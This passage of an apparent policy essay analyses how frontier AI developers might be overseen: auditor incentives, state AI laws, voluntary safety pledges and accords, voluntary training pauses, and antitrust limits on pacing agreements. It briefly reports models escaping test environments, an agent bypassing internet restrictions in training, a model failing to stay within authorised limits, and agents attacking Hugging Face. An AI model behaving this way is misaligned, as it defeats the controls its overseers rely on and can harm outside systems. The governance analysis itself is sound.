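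The government could count smaller failures instead. Models escaped from their test environments in dozens of incidents in 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The government would soon notice a regulator whose clients had eight escapes a year when the target was two. But counting escapes works only if developers report them honestly, and if the developers with the most small failures are also the most likely to have a large one.

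### Shopping for a lenient judge

Developers that can choose their regulator may choose an easy one, which could put pressure on regulators to be lenient. Auditors already face some of this pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

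Whether the threat of losing its licence outweighs this pressure depends on how many clients an auditor has and how likely the government is to catch it. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and one of them has built an unsafe model. If the auditor fails the model, that client leaves for a more lenient competitor. If it passes the model, it keeps the client, but with probability *p* the government finds out and revokes its licence, and it loses all *n* clients. The auditor therefore loses one fee by failing the model and an average of *pn* fees by passing it, so it does better by being honest only if *p* is more than 1/*n*.

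| Clients | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 25% |
| 10 | More than 10% |

Having licensed auditors compete for developers' business would work badly in frontier AI, because there are so few developers. If four developers each had their own auditor, the threat of losing a licence would not keep any of the auditors honest. A single auditor for all four would have less reason to fear losing business if it failed a model, since the developer could not switch to another auditor.

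A bond can deter leniency in an auditor that has few clients to lose. If an auditor with one client had to deposit four times that client's fees, and would forfeit the deposit and its licence if caught being lenient, leniency would lose it money on average whenever the chance of detection exceeded 20 per cent. Alternatively, the state could assign auditors to developers. A developer could not then switch auditors, but an official could assign a harsh one to a company he disliked. Choosing the auditor by lot would avoid both problems.

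Competition between regulators can also undermine the confidence that an assurance game depends on. If one regulator has a reputation for leniency, a pass from it provides little reassurance about its client.

A single body prevents developers from shopping for a lenient regulator and holds them all to the same standard, but its mistakes also affect all of them. If it overlooks a type of deception, no second regulator is likely to catch it, and anyone who captures the body gains control of the whole system. The best compromise seems to be several evaluators that use different methods and a single authority that decides what counts as a pass. American cities had a similar arrangement, with many police patrols and few crime laboratories.

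### Verifiers in California and Illinois

California has begun to build a system with private auditors and a public register. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws for this in 2026, and in September ordered state agencies to put them into effect faster. Random Lengths News describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether models comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

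A register controls who may call themselves an auditor. It does not by itself make a developer hire one, or determine what happens to a model that fails. In November a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, recommended ways for California to go further:

- the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- it would license the verification organisations, and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise;
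- it would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer chose who judged them;
- it could limit the use of AI to design AI;
- it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The first two recommendations resemble a regulatory market, but the third would remove much of the competition. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, that competition comes from developers' freedom to choose their regulator, and the panel evidently worried about how developers would use that freedom.

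The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. A model could fail an audit long before that, for example by helping a tester plan a cyberattack. A sensible law would have milder responses for such a case. The state could publish the result, then require a fix and a second audit, and then hold back the release. These steps would be graduated sanctions like those Elinor Ostrom found in long-lived communities. The panel's proposals need new legislation in any case, and legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December.

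Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some obligations start a year later, and it makes Illinois the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Each state that passes such a law adds another supervisor, and developers may have to satisfy all of them at once.

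Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Department of Commerce would register the evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A federal register would at least stop developers from looking for the state with the weakest auditors. But if the department did the job badly, states would have less power to make up for it.

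### Whether the supervisor becomes the ruler

Supporters of a supervised body claim that the government can restrain the body without taking control of AI. The claim is weaker than it sounds because such a body relies on the government to make firms join. American stockbrokers obey FINRA because federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join it, and a body for frontier AI could bind Meta only if Congress passed a similar requirement. A supervised body therefore fails the strict standard, which allows no superior enforcer. It can still meet the weaker standard if neither the body nor its supervisor has wide discretion over AI.

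The supervisor may be too weak to limit the industry body. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. If CAISI cannot test frontier models thoroughly, it will struggle to tell when the body has passed a model that should have failed.

A supervisor would need fewer staff than the industry body because it could repeat the tests on only a random quarter of the approved models. If the body had approved four unsafe models, the supervisor would have about a 68 per cent chance of retesting at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68). The supervisor would still need its own access to the models and enough skill to run the tests properly.

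A strong supervisor presents the opposite danger. An agency that approves the body's rules, budget and board could get its way by hinting that approval might be slow. The agency would then be in the position of Pettit's doorkeeper. A company might know that it should keep the government happy even if the government never gave it an order.

Developers can already submit models to the White House up to 30 days before release, but the administration has not published how it selects or reviews them, Scripps News reports. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the wide release of new models in 2026 under pressure from the administration, though no law required it. Hassabis thought such improvised arrangements could not last. An industry body with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would probably leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, which may be the best argument for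 a supervised industry body.

The government's control also depends on which of the body's decisions it can overrule. If it can only lift the body's orders, it cannot use the body to stop a company it dislikes. But it could exempt a favoured company from every order, and an administration that opposed regulation could exempt every company. If it can also impose its own orders, it can protect the public from a lax body, but it then controls who may build AI.

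The panel in California would let state officials order a shutdown. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce could only ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Baker Botts, there would have to be a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Such a law would give Commerce little room to favour some developers over others. The same restrictions would work for an industry body, and a court could hear appeals from developers that fail a test or from state attorneys general who dispute a pass.

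The government can supervise the body's tests more lightly than its decisions about whether to stop a model. If the body updated its tests every quarter and the government took two months to approve each update, the tests would be two months out of date on the day they took effect. The government would do better to approve the procedure for writing tests and review individual tests afterwards. A month's delay in correcting a bad test is tolerable, but a month may be too long to leave a dangerous model running or to keep a safe one switched off while competitors catch up.

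## Whether AI developers keep commitments that no one can enforce

Supporters of a public authority, of no authority, of many independent centres and of a supervised industry body disagree partly about facts. Five factual questions matter most in choosing between these options: whether developers keep promises that nobody enforces, whether a safety agreement among rivals turns into a cartel, whether private enforcers stay within their limits, whether verification can replace an authority, and whether divided powers can stop a dangerous project in time. If developers keep unenforced promises, the other four questions matter much less, because nobody needs new power over AI. Developers have made such promises since 2023, so there is a record to examine.

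### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which did not appoint anyone to check whether they kept them. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

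*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on public evidence that each had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

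These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may have been better or worse. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, even if it kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. A high score also doesn't necessarily show that a promise changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI had already used outside testers and published a long safety document for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such things. Still, the low scores on security fit the suspicion that companies keep promises best when doing so takes little money or effort. Strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, whereas many of these companies would have worked on medical AI anyway.

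At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise to stop was formally collective, but each company set its own threshold.

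Most of the leading American developers published a framework in time, but several other signatories did not. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months. It took about six months and faced no penalty for the delay.

In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before publishing the safety documentation. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that the lawmakers thought this violated the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments did not specify exactly what a company had to publish or when, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

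### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise on its own. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now publishes safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and assessments called Risk Reports. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) explains that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

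Anthropic cited competition as its reason for changing its safety commitments, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Semafor reported the change under a less favourable headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A promise to pause only when holding a significant lead cannot produce a joint slowdown, even if every developer makes and keeps it. At most one developer can have such a lead at any time, so if four made the promise, it would bind at most one of them, and none when the race was close. A promise to stop if the others verifiably stop would work better because it could bind all four at once.

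The change also shows a problem with scoring companies on whether they keep their promises. Anthropic wrote the policy, so it could lawfully rewrite it, and did so openly. A researcher who compared its conduct with its current policy might find no breach. But a rival that had slowed down because it trusted the old pledge would have been just as badly off as if Anthropic had broken it.

### The White House Accord

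President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, fits on one page. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory then accepts four "layers of controls and audits":

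1. It will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
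3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls operate as intended.
4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

In the remaining clauses, the companies agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. They accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and commit to taking the steps whether or not a law requires it.

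Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor. Each auditor therefore checks only whether a company's controls do what the company intended. Suppose a developer's only control against hacking is a program that scans 1 per cent of its models' activity. If the program reliably scans that 1 per cent, the control operates as intended, even though the other 99 per cent goes unscanned.

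The Accord also sets no limit on pace, and its six promises are separate, so no signatory's promise depends on what the others do. This suits Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who argued in September that safe deployment was each company's own responsibility rather than a matter for a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The Accord does little for a developer that would slow down if it could be sure its rivals would too.

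Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Zuckerberg called it a start. Similarly, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

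On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and accepted dates for carrying out the four layers. The Standard quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies accepted |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
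| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether companies have met most of them, such as the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor. But a company may hire its auditor a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and its board committee could review compliance on the same day that the standards fall due. A company whose committee never meets could also claim to have complied because it aimed to hold a meeting. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

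### The Dumfries House Principles

A day later, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles that companies had helped to write after a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that ran the discussions, published the principles and said their aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports.

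Under the bolder principles, people must make the decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care, and countries should agree on red lines for dangers such as biological weapons. TVN-2's *El rey Carlos III celebra el lanzamiento de diez principios* quotes another, that no person, company or state should gain unlimited power over others through unaccountable control of AI. A commitment to this would address the main fear about centralised control. But the principles do not specify how much power is too much, so no one could show that a company had broken that commitment.

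LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker reports that they agreed to the principles and that none formally signed. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because a signature would not have added a reporting duty or a penalty. The principles may matter more as a first draft for governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

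### Who monitors, judges and penalises

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability that suits all these promises. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to make it explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost gives top marks to the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI devices, because the agency reviews the evidence, holds public hearings and can withdraw a device from sale. The AI companies' commitments look very different:

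| Commitment | Monitor | Judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None appointed | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | None appointed | None | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | None | None | None |

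Rost compares six arrangements and considers voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though he also says they are the arrangement that governs the most capable AI systems in practice. His ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the table does not depend on them. The Accord is the first of the collective promises to include anyone whose job is to check whether developers keep it.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

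Developers sometimes restrain themselves despite a record of weak promises. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times, though no collective rule compelled them.

In August OpenAI warned that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. It then stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

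OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

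These decisions count against the most pessimistic prediction, that a company in a race will never hold back alone. But they fit a less pessimistic version of the same theory. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a company whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If a fault in its model would lower the company's own payoff by more than 1, it does better to hold back, whatever its rival does. An agent's tendency to act outside its limits is that kind of fault, because customers will not trust the agent with their systems and its victims may sue. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

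The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will fix faults that hurt the developers themselves. They are weaker evidence that developers will act on dangers that fall mostly on other people, or fix faults in a model that gives its developer an advantage even if no one outside the company uses it. A system that speeds up research on its successor may be the hardest to pause, because the company gains from it every day.

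The two companies also paused under outside pressure, as regulators, journalists and politicians were watching them after the summer's incidents. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra if it had faced less scrutiny or been far behind its competitors.

Most of these decisions also did not fulfil a promise. The clearest exception is the August pause on Astra, since OpenAI's own policy requires safeguards during development for models at the highest risk level. A company that stops because it has found a problem shows good judgement, but its rivals need to know whether it would keep a promise to stop even when its managers would rather carry on.

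### When a broken promise becomes deception

American law offers one way to punish a company that breaks a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its policy since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to deceive.

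The FTC has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could do the same with safety commitments. Suppose a developer tells business customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls against hacking, when none has. A bank that bought the model partly because of that claim would have a strong complaint. The December 2026 deadlines make such cases easier to bring, because a company's statements about meeting them are specific enough to be true or false.

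A case about a pledge to train more slowly would be much harder. Customers choose a model for its price and abilities, and the FTC would have to show that a pledge about training the next one affected their choice. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not customers. Pledges that use words such as "robust" and "aim to" are also difficult to prove false. And a developer can usually avoid liability by announcing a new policy before it breaks the old one. Anthropic's revision in February gave customers fair notice, which is all that deception law generally requires for future conduct.

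The penalties arrive late, if at all. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order against further deception, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, and Facebook settled without a fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The fine was substantial, at about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, but it came eight years after the first complaint. AI developers may release several generations of models in a year, so a fine that late would do little to protect a rival that had kept to an agreement.

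California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea more directly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that amount about every eight minutes.

Making such laws tougher could weaken companies' commitments. If a company can be punished only for promises it chose to make, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has one framework for California's law and another for its real decisions, which suggests that this has already begun. A regulator can prevent weaker promises by prescribing what the framework must contain, but then the regulator is setting the commitments instead of the company.

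The FTC's political position is another weakness. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, Duball notes. Yet an FTC official confirmed the next day that the agency was investigating several AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC cannot write developers' promises for them, but it can choose which developers to investigate for breaking them. Trump dismissed two of its Democratic commissioners in 2025, so developers may reasonably wonder whether it would treat his friends and critics the same way.

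### A promise that costs something

The best evidence would be a developer keeping an expensive promise while a rival gained from it. An example with invented numbers shows why this would be much stronger evidence than another short pause. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable rival would keep an expensive promise 90 per cent of the time, and an opportunistic one 15 per cent. After an embarrassing incident, when pausing means giving up little, a reliable rival would pause 95 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 65 per cent.

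| What the rival has done | Chance that it is reliable | Chance that it will keep the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 53% |
| Paused after an embarrassing incident | 59% | 60% |
| Kept a costly promise while a competitor gained | 86% | 79% |

In the assurance game, a company that values racing ahead alone at 2.5 needs to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The cheap pause leaves its confidence below that threshold, while the expensive one raises it well above. If the company valued racing ahead alone at 2.9, it would need to be 91 per cent confident, and even the expensive pause would not raise its confidence that far.

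OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to being an example of a developer keeping a costly promise, since it gave up a finished product while its competitors remained free to release theirs, but OpenAI had not promised to do this. A clear test would require a developer to say beforehand exactly what would make it stop, in terms that outsiders could check. That condition would then have to arise when the company was not far ahead and no law required it to stop. The case would be more convincing if the danger fell mainly on people other than the company's customers.

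The Accord could provide such a test in 2027. Just before a leading developer is due to release a model, an auditor might find that the developer's controls do not work. If the developer held the model back for three months, published the reason, and lost customers to a rival without asking to be released from its promise, sceptics would have to take unenforced commitments more seriously. That would still be only one company, and a joint slowdown needs every leading developer to behave this way. If the developer instead replaced the auditor, or rewrote its controls so that they passed, the Accord would have failed the first time keeping it was expensive.

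## When a safety agreement among rivals becomes a cartel

A developer would find an expensive promise easier to keep if its rivals had made the same promise and would punish whoever broke it. Price-fixing cartels rely on the same monitoring and penalties that would sustain a pacing agreement. Each cartel member could gain by undercutting the others, so the members watch one another and retaliate against cheats.

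The same prisoner's dilemma table can describe a safety agreement or a cartel. Each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, but the table does not show where the extra 2 comes from. It could come from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits everyone, or it could come from customers. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to take customers from one another. If all four halve their spending, they keep the same customers and each saves $10 billion. They would save this much even if there were no danger, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

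### Two tests for agreements between competitors

The main American law against cartels is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A company that slows down on its own does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement.

Courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal, regardless of their motives or effects. The government can prosecute those who make them, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

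For other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", which has three main steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by lowering quality.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

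The choice of test often decides the case. The table applies both tests to three agreements that frontier developers might make.

| Agreement | Probable test | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | Rule of reason | Developers also share launch dates or training plans |
| Use a common test before release | Usually the rule of reason | The test keeps rivals out, or members delay models that pass |
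| Cap the computing power used in training | Possibly condemned outright | The cap itself |

Sharing research is the safest of the three. If one developer tells the others how to catch a model that hides its intentions, each can still train and release whatever it likes. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement may not cover talks about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

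Joint research can also give rivals a way to collude. In the 1950s, American carmakers began to cooperate on technology to reduce exhaust fumes. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the programme to agree that none would install pollution controls before the others. They settled the case without admitting guilt. The case is a warning for AI developers because the carmakers also had a respectable reason to meet, and their cooperation allegedly reduced safety.

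A shared safety test can help competition, since buyers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe. A certificate they trust lets careful developers compete on safety. The agreement becomes harder to defend if all the developers also promise not to release models that fail. A court might then ask why they could not publish the results and let buyers decide.

A cap on training is the riskiest kind of agreement because it limits something developers need to improve their products. Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. The developers could reply that courts condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and that this kind is new. Even if they won that argument, they would still have to show that the cap helped competition.

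### The engineers who would not discuss fees

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

Without examining whether this was true, the Court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. Cars, medicines and many other ordinary products can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that thinks it needs protection from competition has to ask Congress for it.

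This is a serious problem for pacing, because pacing's main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe for people outside the market. If customers would pay for slower development, a developer could profit by slowing down alone. Developers need a pact precisely when customers will not pay for enough safety, and then the pact gets little credit under the rule of reason for the harm it prevents.

The Court did accept that a profession's ethical rules can regulate and promote competition. A body that judges AI models could therefore reject any model that helps a novice make a virus, because developers could still compete to build the best model that doesn't. It would face much greater legal risk if it limited each developer to one new model a year.

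Capability thresholds fall somewhere in between. They should be easier to defend than a fixed cap on computing power, because developers could get past a threshold sooner by improving their safety measures, and so would compete on safety.

### The letter about a boiler

A safety body can also break the law by misjudging a single product. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the product was a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small rival, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay and won over an important customer.

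The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the safety code for boilers, which 46 American states had adopted. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply implying that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

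The Supreme Court held the society liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor gained from. The society had lent its reputation to people who could use it against a competitor, and the Court thought liability would encourage it to supervise them. The organisation did not have to be corrupt for two well-placed volunteers to carry out the scheme with one letter.

A body that judges AI models would face the same danger. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. After *Hydrolevel*, such a body would be wise to keep developers' employees out of decisions about individual models, including informal answers to questions about them. This is awkward for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning, because many of the people who understand the tests work for developers.

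The threat of liability could also make the body too lenient. A developer whose model the body rejects can sue under the Sherman Act for three times its losses. The public has no similar claim if the body passes a dangerous model, because a bad safety decision does not by itself restrain trade.

A state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The US Supreme Court established this in 2015, when it ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists. The board had told people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. California would need to consider this rule if it ever let developers help run its system for verifying AI models.

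### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying chatbot subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and hope to represent other subscribers nationwide. Their only claim, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), is that the four rivals violated Section 1 by agreeing to hold back their products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

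The plaintiffs allege that the companies acted in this order:

- In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Representatives of the companies began to meet regularly.
- On 12 September, Amodei called for coordinated limits, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed his essay.
- Two days later, Altman said that AI progress should be slower than it could be, and that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption.
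- On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Nearly all the evidence is public statements, and the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Acting openly is no defence, since the engineers lost their case even though they had printed their ban in a code of ethics.

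The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Courts dismiss such cases early unless the alleged facts make an agreement plausible. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion and does not commit Musk's company to anything. Altman promised to let in evaluators, but that does not limit how fast OpenAI can improve its models. The regular meetings are better evidence against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though companies can meet to discuss safety without agreeing to slow down.

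Harm will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition, a loss they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the effect has not yet shown up in the products. In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If releases became much rarer after September, the plaintiffs could compare them with that earlier pace, but they would still have to show that an agreement caused the slowdown.

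Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost very little. If 50 million people each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant, so a developer that joined a pacing pact would risk paying the other members' shares as well as its own.

Such lawsuits might discourage companies even from slowing down on their own. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have been clearly legal if nobody had talked about pacing. After September, a plaintiff could present a pause like that as evidence that OpenAI was honouring an agreement with its rivals. A cautious lawyer might advise a company planning a pause to record its own reasons and stop praising its rivals' restraint.

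The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October, in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, that the plaintiffs opposed both moves. By 16 November a judge had refused to let the company split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. The court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

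The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to regulation, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares Amodei's fear of AI but wants someone else in charge of its safety. He says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

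### What the research act protects

Companies that cooperate on research have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

The Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. This makes cooperation less risky, but the members can still lose a case.

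A joint project to detect deception in models would fit the Act well. The Act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it would not cover a cap on training. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the joint work does not reasonably require.

The 2004 amendment might cover a common test. It protects a standards body if its procedures are open, balance the interests of those affected, and include due process, appeals and consensus. A body run by three developers might struggle to show that it balanced those interests. Even if the body qualified, the amendment would not protect the companies taking part. They would have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason, under which a fair and open procedure would still help them.

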